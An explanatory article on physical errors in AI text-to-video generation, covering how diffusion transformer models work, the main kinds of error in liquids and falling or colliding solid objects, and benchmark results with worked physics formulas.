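# Physical errors in text-to-video generation: liquids, solid objects, object permanence and human movement, and how they are categorised

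## How text-to-video models work and what counts as a physical error

A text-to-video model is an AI system that produces a short video from a written description, called a prompt. Developers train it on a very large collection of videos and captions. ByteDance, Google, Kling and Runway are among the companies that offer such models, and a typical clip lasts between a few seconds and half a minute. Many clips look like camera footage at first but contain physical errors, which are events that could not happen in the real world. For example, milk runs into a glass without raising the level, a chair floats off the ground, or a man walks behind another man and never comes out the other side. These errors spoil a clip for an advertiser or film-maker. They matter more to developers who hope to turn these models into simulators of the physical world, because they make a simulator's predictions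 unreliable.

### How a model makes a clip

Most current models follow broadly the same steps, which OpenAI describes in *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), the technical report on its first video model, Sora.

Raw video contains too much data to process directly. Ten seconds of full high-definition footage at 24 frames a second come to about 500 million pixels. A compression network reduces the video to a much smaller block of numbers, shrinking it in time, height and width, and a second network, the decoder, learns to turn such blocks back into pixels. The software then divides the block into patches, each covering a small area of the picture over a short stretch of time.

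The main network learns to remove noise from these patches. During training, engineers take the patches of a real video, mix random numbers into them, and have the network predict the clean patches from the noisy ones and the caption. OpenAI did not publish its exact formula, but a common textbook version is short. Write x for the clean patches, ε for the random noise and c for the caption. The noisy patches are

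xₜ = aₜx + bₜε

where t sets how much noise goes in. Training adjusts the network f to make the average of

‖x − f(xₜ, t, c)‖²

as small as possible. In words, the network should guess the original numbers as closely as it can.

The model starts a new clip from a grid of patches of pure noise, and the grid's dimensions set the video's length and shape. It removes the noise gradually, guided by the prompt at each step, and the decoder turns the result into frames. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, an interview with the developers, one of them explained that most competing models in the United States and China also use this design, called a diffusion transformer, and that it generates the whole video at once. Frames 39 and 40 therefore form at the same time, rather than frame 40 being computed from frame 39.

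No step in this sequence computes a force, a mass or a volume. A physics engine, the software that moves objects in a video game, stores each object's position, speed and mass and applies Newton's laws to calculate what happens next. A video model of this kind does not store these quantities. Its training formula penalises patches with the wrong numbers, but adds no further penalty if those errors make half a litre of water disappear. OpenAI wrote that Sora had no "explicit inductive biases for 3D, objects, etc." and that any regularity it showed, such as people persisting while hidden, came from training at scale. Researchers disagree about how much physics a network can learn this way.

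### Text alone, a first frame, or a video to continue

Users can prompt a model in three ways, and studies of physical errors differ in which they use. With text alone, the model generates every detail the prompt doesn't specify, such as the size of a glass, how full it is and where the camera is. Raters then have no real outcome to compare the clip with, so they can judge only whether the events on screen are possible. In image-to-video generation, the user also supplies the first frame. This fixes the objects and their starting positions but not how they are moving, since a ball photographed in mid-air may be rising or falling. In the third method, the user supplies a video for the model to continue, which also shows the objects' motion. If researchers have filmed what happened next, they can compare the generated continuation with the real footage.

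Sora accepted all three kinds of input and could extend a clip backwards in time. *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles* (Motamed, 2026) describes a dataset for testing physical understanding. It contains 396 eight-second videos covering 66 scenarios, including collisions, occlusion and fluid flow.

OpenAI used a language model to expand short user prompts into long, detailed captions before passing them to Sora. The text behind a clip may therefore include details that the user never typed, which makes it harder to judge what was or wasn't requested in the prompt.

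Public rankings also separate text-to-video from image-to-video. The testing firm Artificial Analysis shows users two anonymous clips made from the same prompt and computes a score from their votes. In June 2026, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 were tied for first place on its *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, well ahead of Kling 3.0, Google's Veo 3.1 and OpenAI's Sora 2. In August, Seedance 2.0, MiniMax H3 and Google's Gemini Omni Flash were close together at the top of its *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*.

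The order had changed again by late November. The Chinese trade-press report *视频模型黑马杀到全球第一，30秒长镜头一次生成，价格打到Seedance 1/10* (智东西, 2026) put the start-up Sand.ai's MAGI-2 first in image-to-video, ahead of Seedance 2.5. MAGI-2 makes up to 30 seconds of high-definition video in one pass. On Arena, which also ranks models by blind votes, Seedance 2.0, Seedance 2.5 and Alibaba's Wan 3.0 held sixth to eighth place in the week to 15 November, according to *AI大模型周榜* (IT之家, 2026).

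These rankings are all based on which clip people preferred. A voter may well choose the better-looking of two clips without noticing that its water level is wrong, so a high rank is weak evidence of physical accuracy.

### What a physical error is

A physical error is anything visible in a generated clip that could not happen in the real world and that the prompt did not ask for. A coin passing through a table is an error, but an event that is only unlikely, such as a coin landing on its edge, is not.

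Liquids provide the clearest examples of physical errors. When someone pours milk into a half-full glass, the level has to rise. A clip in which it doesn't rise violates mass conservation, the rule that matter neither appears nor disappears. Solid objects have to keep their shape and need something to hold them up. In an early Sora clip that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticises in *Sora's Surreal Physics*, a chair levitates and changes shape as it moves.

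The same clip contains a failure of object permanence, the principle that things continue to exist while they are out of sight. A man in a tan shirt walks behind a man in a blue shirt, the camera pans round, and the man in tan has disappeared. The remaining class is errors in human bodies. Futurism spotted an example in a showcase clip from Sora's 2024 launch, in which a woman walks down a Tokyo street and her left and right legs swap places around 16 and 31 seconds in. A single frame of the walk might look normal, so this is a dynamic error, one that viewers can see only by comparing frames.

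### Four things that are easily confused with it

Blur, flicker and ugly colours are faults of picture quality, which is separate from physical accuracy. A clip can be sharp and still show a man vanishing, or show a physically correct splash despite being blurred. The Decoder made the same distinction in its report on a 2026 benchmark, saying that video generators had made real progress in resolution, length and controllability without becoming reliable models of the world. The boundary is partly a matter of convention, though. If a cup disappears for three frames, one rater will call it an image glitch and another a breach of object permanence.

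Prompt adherence, or how closely the clip matches the prompt, is also separate from physical accuracy. If the prompt asks for a woman filling a glass and the clip shows her drinking from one, the physics may still be faultless. The two qualities can also conflict. In *Sora 2 is here* (2025), OpenAI called earlier video models "overoptimistic" because they would distort reality to carry out a prompt. For example, when a basketball player misses a shot, the ball may jump to the hoop. A rater who checks only whether the ball went in will mark that clip as a success.

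Some prompts ask for something impossible. The showcase for Runway's Gen-4.5 model includes a whale flying through a mountain range, but the whale's flight is not an error because the prompt asked for it. Two benchmarks (fixed sets of prompts with a scoring method) cover such requests.

For *Impossible Videos*, Bai, Ci and Shou (2025) wrote 260 prompts that break physical, biological, geographical or social laws and gave them, as text alone, to ten models of the time, including Sora, Kling 1.5 and Mochi 1. In one prompt, a person pours milk into a half-full glass but the amount in the glass does not change. The constant level is correct for that prompt but would be a physical error if the prompt asked for ordinary pouring, so such a clip can't be classified without reading the prompt.

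Human annotators gave each video two yes-or-no labels, one for picture quality and one for whether it showed the impossible event in the prompt. The best model, Mochi 1, passed both checks in only 37.3% of its videos. Sora passed on picture quality in 98.4% of its videos but showed the requested event in only 26.0%, and in 15.3% when the prompt asked for something that broke a physical law. Bai and colleagues found that many failed videos contained the right objects behaving normally. Because these physically correct videos fail the benchmark, a low score doesn't measure how often a model makes physical errors that nobody requested.

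Tilak, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *BRITE*, tested newer models in the same spirit, also with text alone. They took 100 prompts in four categories: physical, biological, social and temporal, the last for altered time, such as shattered glass that reassembles itself. Five models produced one video for each prompt, and two human annotators judged the 500 videos with the help of 1,364 narrow yes-or-no questions. For a flame that runs backwards, one question is whether the ash turns back into wood. The preprint, dated June 2026, gives these shares of questions answered as the prompt required:

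| Model | Physical | Temporal | All four categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway Gen-4.5 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Sora 2 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Qwen 3 Max | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| PixVerse 5.5 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

These figures look far better than those of *Impossible Videos*, but part of the gap comes from the scoring. If a prompt asks for a barking cat on a porch, BRITE gives the video credit for containing a cat and a porch even if the cat does not bark. The five models averaged 0.90 for showing the right subject, 0.94 for the setting and only 0.59 for the action, which is usually the impossible part. Tilak and colleagues also told their annotators to give unclear cases the benefit of the doubt and to overlook brief glitches. These instructions are sensible for measuring prompt adherence but would be too lenient for counting physical errors.

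Finally, whether a clip contains a physical error is a separate question from whether it is real or synthetic. A generated clip may contain no physical errors, and a genuine recording of a magic trick may seem to contain several. Bai and colleagues tested AI models that analyse video on each task separately. Skill at detecting synthetic video was evidently a poor guide to skill at noticing physical errors. Video-LLaVA and LLaVA-Next were almost equally good at telling generated clips from real ones, with 72.7% and 73.2% correct. When they had to choose which of five descriptions identified what was impossible in a clip, LLaVA-Next scored 86.4% and Video-LLaVA 26.8%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing.

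### What the developers have admitted

Developers have listed their models' faults when announcing them. When OpenAI announced the first Sora in February 2024, it listed glass that does not shatter properly, food that does not change correctly when someone eats it, objects that appear from nowhere, and incoherence in long clips. It said that people and objects persisted after going out of view "often, though not always". The launch page also described a cookie that has no bite mark after a person bites it, and listed confusion between left and right, which the definition above treats as a failure of prompt adherence, not a physical error.

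OpenAI released Sora 2 in September 2025. The company said that a missed basketball shot would now rebound off the backboard, but conceded that the model was "far from perfect". It withdrew Sora as a product in April 2026, though The Decoder reports that it kept the team together to work on world models, which are meant to predict how an environment will change.

Runway's announcement of Gen-4.5, in December 2025, has the more useful list, because it names kinds of failure and illustrates each. Runway (2025) gave three limitations, which it described as common to video generation models: effects that come before their causes, as when a door opens before anyone presses the handle; objects that vanish or appear unexpectedly, such as a cup that is gone after something has passed in front of it; and "success bias", as when a badly aimed kick still scores. OpenAI had attributed this overoptimism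 to earlier systems in September, and two months later Runway still described it as a problem for the field. Trouble with object permanence had also lasted from the first Sora to Gen-4.5, which led the Artificial Analysis text-to-video ranking at its release.

Neither company said how often these faults occur. Runway also claims on its page that Gen-4.5 has "unprecedented physical accuracy" and that its liquids flow with proper dynamics, and offers selected clips as evidence. Because admitting a fault goes against a seller's interest, the admissions are good evidence that the faults exist. Tests by people who did not choose the clips are needed to establish how often the faults occur and whether the claim about liquids is true.

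## Liquids: pouring, filling and splashing

A few lines of arithmetic are enough for a rough check of whether a generated liquid behaves as it should. Pouring is the most convenient case. The liquid leaves one container, falls through the air and collects in another, and each stage has its own rule.

### What a correct pour requires

Suppose someone pours 200 ml of water into a cylindrical glass with an inner radius of 3 cm. The base has an area of π × 3² ≈ 28.3 cm², so the level must rise by

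200 / 28.3 ≈ 7.1 cm

The stream has to change shape on the way down. If the water leaves the spout at 0.5 m/s and falls 20 cm, gravity speeds it up to

v = √(0.5² + 2 × 9.81 × 0.20) ≈ 2.0 m/s

The same volume of water passes every height of a steady stream each second. Where the water moves four times as fast, the stream has a quarter of the cross-section, so a round stream is about half as wide.

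The jug must empty as the glass fills. At every moment

volume in jug + volume in the air + volume in glass = constant

If the stream has a cross-section of 1 cm² at the spout, 50 ml of water leaves the jug each second and the pour takes four seconds. The water takes about 0.16 seconds to fall, so roughly 8 ml are in the air at any time. The level in the glass rises by 1.8 cm a second, or about 1.1 mm per frame at 16 frames a second.

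These calculations ignore air resistance and friction, which matter little for water falling 20 cm. A rater seldom knows the radius of a generated glass and can't check its level to the millimetre, but can still be certain that the jug's level should fall, the glass's level should rise and the stream should narrow.

### The recurrent errors

*Physics-Grounded Fluid Video Generation* (Su, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes most of the known liquid errors, mainly using clips from Alibaba's open model Wan2.1. In some clips the level in the glass doesn't rise as liquid pours in, and in others the volume suddenly jumps. Both errors violate conservation of mass. *PhyGround* (2026) illustrates another violation, in which an object sinks into a drink without raising its level, although it must push aside its own volume of liquid.

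The liquid level can also stop rising while the glass is off camera. *The World is Your Canvas* (December 2025) presents a model that users steer with reference images, drawn paths and text, and reports one clip with this error. The camera shows a glass filling, tilts up to a window and then returns to the glass. The level rises correctly while the glass is in view, but is barely higher when the camera returns than when it tilted away.

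A poured stream may break apart in mid-air, which violates continuity, the rule that whatever flows past one point must flow past the next. This error can be hard to identify because surface tension also breaks a real trickle into drops, but real drops keep falling and add up to the volume that left the spout. A stream may also emerge from the wall of a cup instead of its rim, which violates solidity, the principle that matter can't pass through a solid object.

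Liquid that bounces up without cause or hangs in the air breaks the law of gravity. Su and colleagues also found water from a watering can that moved as if on a hinge. Real water can't do this, because each part of the stream follows its own curve after it leaves the spout. When the can turns, the change has to travel down the stream. For objects in a liquid, *PhyMetric* (Meng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a buoyant object, which the liquid should hold up instead of letting it drift about.

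A stream that hits a surface at a slant should splash more liquid forwards than back because of its momentum, but generated splashes often spread regardless of the direction of impact. Su and colleagues frequently saw this error in clips from CogVideoX-5B, another open model.

Models can also make errors when coloured liquids mix. *When Physical Preferences Meet Semantic Constraints* (2026) reports that the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan failed to produce the colour change when a text-only prompt asked for the mixing but did not name the resulting colour. It still failed after each of several kinds of extra training. When the prompt said the result was orange, the paper's own training method succeeded, but two rival methods still failed. This success shows that the model can follow a colour instruction, which is easier than working out what mixing does.

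All these descriptions are based on selected examples. Su and colleagues did not count the errors by type, so their study can't show whether static liquid levels are more common than broken streams.

### Extra training on pouring videos

In a July 2026 preprint, Su and colleagues blamed the errors largely on training data. Ordinary video collections have captions but almost no explicit information about motion, so a model can learn what water looks like without learning how it moves. They built a collection that supplies this information and used it to train Wan2.1 further.

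The researchers used a simulator to produce 1,458 videos of a container tipping over and emptying. These covered six containers, from a shallow bowl to a mug, with three settings each for tilt direction, tilt speed, final angle, drop height and volume. Another 180 simulated videos showed liquid sloshing after a sideways push. The researchers added 2,320 real videos to these 1,638 simulated ones, finding them by searching stock-footage captions for names of liquids and pouring verbs.

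They also gave the model a second decoder, about 2% of the size of the one that produces the frames, to predict optical flow. Optical flow records, for every pixel, how far and in which direction the picture content moves before the next frame. If the target motion at a pixel is (u, v) and the decoder predicts (û, v̂), the error is

√((u − û)² + (v − v̂)²)

Training reduced both the average of this error and the usual picture errors. Two smaller penalties discouraged motion that changed abruptly across the picture or between frames. The target motions came from RAFT, a program that estimates optical flow from video, so nobody had to label the real clips by hand.

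The flow decoder passes its intermediate results to the picture decoder through connections that start at zero, so the model initially behaves as before and the motion information enters gradually during training. Su and colleagues left the main denoising network unchanged. Their method can alter how the model renders a planned movement but cannot change the plan itself, which may limit how much it can correct.

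Su and colleagues gave their image-to-video model the tenth frame as well as the first, which shows how fast the container is turning. They set aside 1,515 real videos for testing and wrote 18 more prompts, using an image generator to make the first frames. Each generated clip was 81 frames long, or about five seconds.

The main score comes from a model judge, an AI model that rates clips in place of a human. Su and colleagues had it rate physical plausibility from 1 to 5, following the method of VideoPhy-2, an earlier benchmark. "Physical commonsense" is the percentage of clips that score at least 4. A stricter measure counts only clips that also score at least 4 for matching the prompt.

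| Model and test | Physical commonsense, before → after | Physics and prompt, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1 1.3B, real first frames | 66.92 → 70.77 | 56.92 → 60.00 |
| Wan2.1 14B, real first frames | 70.00 → 78.75 | 57.50 → 61.25 |
| Wan2.1 1.3B, generated first frames | 70.59 → 76.47 | 70.59 → 76.47 |

These percentages appear to come from a small number of clips. No whole number of clips out of 1,515 gives 66.92% or 70.00%. The smaller model's figures fit a test of 130 clips, and the larger model's fit a test of 80. If those were the test sizes, the gains on real first frames were five clips for the smaller model and seven for the larger. The figures in the third row fit a test of 17 clips and a gain of one. Differences this small could easily arise by chance.

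The human study gives better support. Thirty-six people rated the realism of clips of ten liquid scenes from 1 to 4, without knowing which model had made them. The retrained model averaged 2.87, the unmodified Wan2.1 1.3B model 2.25 and CogVideoX-5B 1.25. The ratings clearly rank the three models, but they do not isolate physics because realism includes picture quality. The model judge's scores differed much less between systems. On a sample of 51 clips, CogVideoX-5B and Wan2.1 both scored 62.75% for physical commonsense, although people rated them a full point apart on the ten scenes.

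Su and colleagues also report that the predicted flow matched the flow in the finished clips to within 0.54 pixels on average. This measures whether the two decoders' outputs match, so a clip in which the water level never rose could score just as well if the predicted motion was equally wrong.

Using a larger model did not by itself eliminate the errors. The unmodified 14B model still produced liquid levels that did not rise and hinge-like streams of water. After the extra training, about 21% of the larger model's clips and 29% of the smaller model's still fell below the judge's pass mark, and the study does not break these failures down. The training covered only pouring and sloshing, and Su and colleagues left boiling, freezing and the mixing of liquids of different thickness to future work.

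### Comparing the motion with a simulation

The scoring method behind these percentages has a particular weakness with liquids. In October 2026, Huang, Liu and colleagues used it in *Fluid-Gen-Zero* on 43 scenes of objects moving in or on liquids, such as a pear spinning on a sea of milky oil. They had simulated each scene, so they could also compare the generated motion with the simulation.

MotionCraft, a method that shifts the picture frame by frame to follow a simulation, got the highest VideoPhy-2 score, 4.81 out of 5. Yet its liquid strayed furthest from the simulated motion among the methods for which Huang and colleagues measured this. PhysGen3D came second with 4.79, although it moved the object across liquid that barely moved. Huang and colleagues concluded that the score can favour smooth, restrained motion. Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025) had already found in *LikePhys* that,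 for running taps and falling drops, the VideoPhy-2 judge tended to rank models in the opposite order to human raters.

The pouring study's training penalised abrupt changes in motion, so some of the rise in its score may reflect smoother clips instead of better physics. The human ratings suggest that smoothness is not the whole explanation.

Huang and colleagues' own measure compares optical flow inside the liquid with the flow in the simulation. They tested three image-to-video systems that accept instructions about motion:

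| System | Liquid motion error, unaided | With the simulation guiding noise removal |
|---|---|---|
| VACE (1.3B) | 6.45 | 2.07 |
| Tora (5B) | 3.95 | 0.84 |
| WanMove (14B) | 5.18 | 0.83 |

VACE's result is the most informative because its liquid moved differently from the simulation even though the unaided model had received a dense map of the simulated motion as part of its input, whereas Tora and WanMove had received only the paths of a few points. The comparison is limited because a clip can differ from one simulated outcome and still show something physically possible.

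In *WMEVAL* (October 2026), Hu, Huang and colleagues also compared generated liquid with a simulation. They tested interactive world models, which generate video step by step in response to a user's controls. Ordinary text-to-video models take no such controls, so the results apply to them only loosely.

The test scene is a sealed, half-filled glass bottle that the user can move and turn. Hu and colleagues built it in Unity, a game engine, and gave the simulation and the models the same starting picture and matching actions. No liquid can leave a sealed bottle, so its volume must stay constant. When the bottle accelerates steadily sideways, the surface should tilt by an angle θ, where

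tan θ = a/g

Here a is the sideways acceleration and g is gravity. An acceleration of 2 m/s² tilts the surface by about 11.5°. Once the push ends, the liquid should rock back and forth at a rate that depends on the container, and gradually settle.

Two models, Google's Project Genie and HY-WorldPlay, each generated five clips for each of four cases: a bottle at rest, a brief disturbance, a long sideways push, and a push that alternated faster and faster. An image-tracking program, SAM 2, outlined the liquid in each frame. Hu and colleagues then took four measurements from the outline. Writing A for the area it encloses, they were:

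- the fluctuation in volume, taken as the standard deviation of A divided by its average;
- the drift in volume, taken as the slope of A over time divided by its average;
- the tilt of a straight line fitted to the upper edge;
- the mix of frequencies at which the upper edge moved up and down.

The table gives the average difference from the simulation, so zero would be a perfect match.

| Measure | Project Genie | HY-WorldPlay |
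|---|---|---|
| Area fluctuation | 0.171 | 0.015 |
| Area drift per second | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| Surface tilt | 8.87° | 9.62° |
| Sloshing frequencies (0 to 2) | 1.243 | 1.203 |

HY-WorldPlay kept the visible amount of liquid nearly constant, while Project Genie's drift differed from the simulation's by 1.7% of the average area per second. Neither model got the surface right, with tilt errors of about 15° for Project Genie and 16° for HY-WorldPlay during the long push. Even with the bottle at rest, when the surface should be flat, the errors averaged 5.1° and 6.4° respectively. The frequency scores were well above 1, on a scale where 2 means that two patterns have nothing in common.

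The area figures need more caution than the others. Even in the simulation's clean images, only 44–50% of the tracked region was liquid, and the rest was glass, reflections and background seen through the bottle. Project Genie sometimes drew the liquid region at up to 16 times its proper area. Fifteen of the 40 clips failed the researchers' validity rule for comparison, but the averages above include them. Hu and colleagues trust the tilt and frequency measures more, which depend only on the upper edge.

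Hu and colleagues use a formula for sloshing in a closed container as their reference, rather than a solution of the full equations of fluid flow. They exclude pouring and splashing, so a model could pass this test and still generate unrealistic video of a glass being filled.

### Evidence from smoke and fire

*FluidGen* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) studied smoke, fire and explosions, and left liquids to later work. It is relevant here because gases obey the same basic equations of flow as liquids, and because it started from the 14B image-to-video version of Wan2.1. Given one image, the unmodified model produced motion that diverged from footage of real fluids and colours that drifted over time.

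Researchers retrained a video model to predict each pixel's velocity as well as the picture, using 13,125 simulated videos and about 22,000 real ones. In a second stage, the model generated four clips for each input, a formula scored their predicted velocities for properties such as swirling, and training favoured the best clip over the worst. The researchers then compared generated clips with 15 filmed sequences. A standard measure of the statistical distance between generated and real video fell from 569.7 to 192.1 after the first stage, then rose slightly to 199.2 after the second.

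Comparison with real footage is stronger evidence than a model judge's rating. However, the test sequences came from the same collection as 15,570 of the training videos, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with that footage. Both models improved after training on more videos of fluids and learning to predict motion. Either change might account for much of the gain, since neither Zheng and colleagues nor Su and colleagues report a version trained on the same videos without the motion prediction.

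### Why liquids are harder than solids

Twelve numbers describe the motion of a rigid ball: three for its position, three for its orientation and six for how fast these change. A liquid has a different velocity at every point, and it can split, merge and take the shape of its container. A text-to-video model must get all of this right at once, and nothing in its design keeps the liquid's total volume fixed.

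Training gives the model little help with this. Zheng and colleagues argue that when a model learns from pictures alone, errors in appearance dominate, so subtle errors in physics have little effect. In a 512-by-512-pixel video covering 30 cm, the level in the glass from the start of this section rises by about two rows of pixels per frame. If it never rises, the error covers less than 5% of the picture by the end of the pour, and clear water changes even those pixels only slightly.

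Liquids are also harder to check. A program can follow a ball by its centre, but Huang and colleagues point out that a spreading liquid has no single centre worth following, so they measured motion across the whole liquid region. *RigidBench* (August 2026), a benchmark for solid objects, leaves fluids out because they would need different measurements. One camera shows a liquid's outline but not its depth, so volume is usually a guess. In a splash, tiny differences at impact produce different droplets, so a correct clip need not match every droplet in a recording.

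The evidence that models handle liquids worse than solids is less settled. Yuan and colleagues tested 12 text-to-video models in October 2025 with pairs of simulated videos that differed only in whether they obeyed a physical rule. They added the same noise to both videos and had the model remove it. A model failed on a pair if it removed the noise from the impossible video at least as well as from the correct one, so guessing would give a 50% error rate.

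Averaging the columns in the paper's results table gives error rates of about 56% for cloth, 52% for rigid objects, 48% for fluids and 42% for shadows, although its text states that fluids had the highest average. The particular scene mattered more than the category. Wan2.1 14B had an error rate of 15% on falling droplets and 64% on a flowing river, while the four oldest designs had 60% or more on the droplets and between 40% and 46% on the river.

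## Solid objects: falling, contact and collision

A rigid body is an object that keeps its shape as it moves, such as a billiard ball or a brick. Short formulas describe how it should fall and collide.

### What correct motion requires

An object that falls from rest through a height h lands after a time t, where

h = ½gt²

and g is 9.81 m/s² on Earth. A fall from 1.25 m takes

t = √(2 × 1.25 / 9.81) ≈ 0.50 s

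or about 12 frames at 24 frames per second. Rearranging the formula gives a clip's effective gravity, 2h/t². If the ball takes 24 frames to land, the effective gravity is 2.5 m/s², about a quarter of Earth's.

Such a slow fall isn't necessarily a physical error. The clip may be in slow motion, since playing real footage at half speed also stretches the fall to 24 frames. Or the viewer may have misjudged the scale, since a drop of about 5 m does take one second. Viewers can't determine scale from a single picture, because a scene twice as large, filmed from twice as far away, looks the same. But a fall in the larger scene takes 1.41 times as long.

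The spacing of the ball's positions is a check on free fall that works even when the scale and playback speed are unknown. In the 1.25 m fall, the ball drops about 8 cm in the first eighth of a second, then 23, 38 and 54 cm in the next three, a ratio of 1:3:5:7. A heavy ball that covers equal distances in equal times after its release isn't falling freely.

For a collision, suppose a ball moving at speed u hits an equal ball at rest, head-on. Total momentum (mass times velocity) stays the same, so the speeds afterwards must add up to u. The bounciness e is the speed at which the balls separate divided by the speed at which they met. Together these conditions give

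speed of the first ball = (1 − e)u/2

speed of the struck ball = (1 + e)u/2

If a ball moving at 2 m/s hits a stationary ball of equal mass head-on, and the coefficient of restitution e is 0.8, the first ball continues at 0.2 m/s and the struck ball leaves at 1.8 m/s. If e is 1, the first ball stops, and if e is 0, both move off at 1 m/s. A viewer who doesn't know e can still be sure that the first ball must slow down and the struck ball must move. A ball that bounces off the floor rises to e² times its original height, so a ball with e = 0.8 dropped from 1.25 m rebounds to 0.8 m.

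An object at rest needs support below its centre of mass. A uniform plank on a table tips once more than half its length hangs over the edge.

### The recurrent errors

Objects in generated videos often fall with the wrong acceleration or don't fall at all. In *PISA Experiments*, Li, Michel and colleagues (2025) gave eight models a picture of an object in mid-air and asked for a video of it falling. In many clips the object never moved, and in some it rose. Objects that did fall often fell slowly or drifted sideways.

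Floating can also begin partway through a movement. *Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) describes pendulum weights that swing to the middle and stop there, in clips from both the 5B and 14B versions of Wan2.2. Nvidia's Cosmos 2.5 2B generated two balls that hung in the air from the start.

Other errors concern contact. A can on a table should move when something hits it, and not before. *PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten image-to-video models on household chains of events, such as a book sliding into a can, by checking whether pairs of objects started to move in the right order. In correct simulated videos, 99% of pairs passed, compared with 54% for MiniMax-H3 and between 1% and 28% for the other nine models. A pair also failed if an object never moved, so these figures do not distinguish objects that moved without being hit from objects that were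 hit but did not move.

Objects may also respond wrongly to a collision. In Principia's ramp scenes, Cosmos 2.5 14B made rolling balls jump on top of the wooden blocks in their path, and the blocks hardly moved. *GeoFlip Preview* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows a stack from which only the top block should fall, but Wan2.2 also overturned the middle block.

A video violates solidity if two solid objects pass through each other or fuse when they touch. These errors are hard to measure from a single camera because a ball that passes through a post can look like one that passes behind it. Neither GeoFlip nor *RigidBench* reports them separately.

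Finally, rigid objects may bend, break or turn into something else. Li and colleagues' GeoFlip examples include a rigid object that SkyReels-V2 bent and extra fragments that I2VGen-XL added to a scene. In clips from Wan2.2 5B, Thozhiyoor and colleagues found a third ball in a two-ball drop and rolling cylinders that changed into different objects.

### How fast generated objects fall

For the PISA study, published in March 2025, Li and colleagues hung household objects from a thin wire, released them and filmed 361 drops with phones on tripods. They gave each video model the first frame and, where it accepted text, a caption such as "a ball falls". They then used the tracker SAM 2 to outline the object in every frame of the real and generated videos, and compared the outlines.

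Frames were matched by each video's stated frame rate, so a slow-motion clip would count as wrong. Of the eight models, CogVideoX-5B came closest to the filmed drops, but its outlines overlapped the real ones by only 8.0% on average, compared with 6.5% for Sora. Overlap is a harsh measure for small objects, since a ball displaced by its own width scores zero.

Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, measured the speed of the fall directly. They used Blender, a 3D graphics program, to draw 75 scenes of a sports ball between 0.5 and 4 m above the ground. They gave six models the first frame and a text prompt, and used SAM 2 to track the ball until it landed. They calculated the effective gravity from the known height and the landing time.

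They also drew 50 scenes with two identical balls at different heights and timed each ball over the same distance after release. The times should be equal. In the table, a positive lag means the upper ball was slower.

| Model | Mean effective gravity (m/s²) | Median (m/s²) | Mean lag of the upper ball (frames) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 2.27 | 2.08 | +6.7 |
| Wan 14B | 2.18 | 1.19 | +2.2 |
| Hunyuan | 1.97 | 1.15 | not reported |
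| Cosmos 2B | 1.85 | 1.30 | −2.8 |
| Wan 5B | 1.81 | 1.24 | −4.2 |
| Cosmos 14B | 1.51 | 1.01 | +4.0 |

All the averages are close to the Moon's gravity, 1.6 m/s². At Veo 3's average, a fall from 1.25 m would take about 25 frames instead of 12.

The researchers tested whether unclear scale or slow motion could explain the low accelerations. To make the scale clearer, they stated the drop height, the ball's diameter and the camera's distance in the prompt. Wan 5B's average acceleration rose slightly to 2.06 m/s², but Veo 3's fell to 1.63 m/s². To test for slow motion, they estimated each model's average delay from 30 scenes and sped up the other 45 accordingly. Veo 3's average rose to 9.39 m/s², close to Earth's gravity, but individual clips ranged from 1.26 to 29.11 m/s².

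That spread rules out a single slow-motion setting for each model, but each clip could still have its own playback speed. The two-ball scenes address this possibility because slow motion delays both balls in a clip equally, so it can't make one fall faster than the other. However, the lags varied a lot around their averages. Veo 3's ranged from −42 to +28 frames, so the upper ball was not slower in every clip.

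### Comparing two objects in one clip

The same group extended the two-object method to eight kinds of motion in *Principia*, published in September 2026. Thozhiyoor and colleagues filmed pairs of objects that should move in a fixed relation to each other. For example, a block sliding down a slope at angle θ accelerates at

a = g(sin θ − μ cos θ)

where μ measures friction. The formula doesn't contain the mass, so a heavy and a light block of the same material should reach the bottom together, whatever the camera's frame rate or the size of the ramp.

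The researchers edited the first frames to remove the experimenter and some of the equipment, and made further versions with new backgrounds, for a total of 529 scenes. Six models received a frame and a text prompt. A newer tracking program, SAM 3, followed both objects. If a and b are two measured quantities that should be equal, the score is

1 − |a − b| / (|a| + |b|)

Blocks that take 20 and 30 frames to arrive therefore score 0.8. For projectiles and for balls that push blocks, the researchers checked only which object travelled farther. A clip scored zero if its objects did not move in roughly the right direction.

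The table shows four of the eight kinds of motion. The last row gives the scores for real footage, which are slightly below 1 because of measurement error.

| Model | Falling | Bouncing | Sliding | Pushing a block | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 14B | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Gemini Omni Flash | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
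| Wan2.2 5B | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Cosmos 2.5 14B | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Cosmos 2.5 2B | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Real footage | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 | not reported |

Collisions had by far the lowest scores of these four. A model that randomly moved one block farther than the other would be right about half the time, so scores near zero suggest a more basic failure. The published examples support this reading, as both blocks travelled the same distance in Veo 3.1's clip and hardly moved in one from Cosmos 2.5 14B.

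The averages don't show how badly the motion went wrong. A clip in which nothing falls scores zero, so it lowers the average more than a clip in which two balls fall at visibly different rates. Thozhiyoor and colleagues also did not automatically distinguish clips with wrong motion from clips with missing, extra or badly deformed objects.

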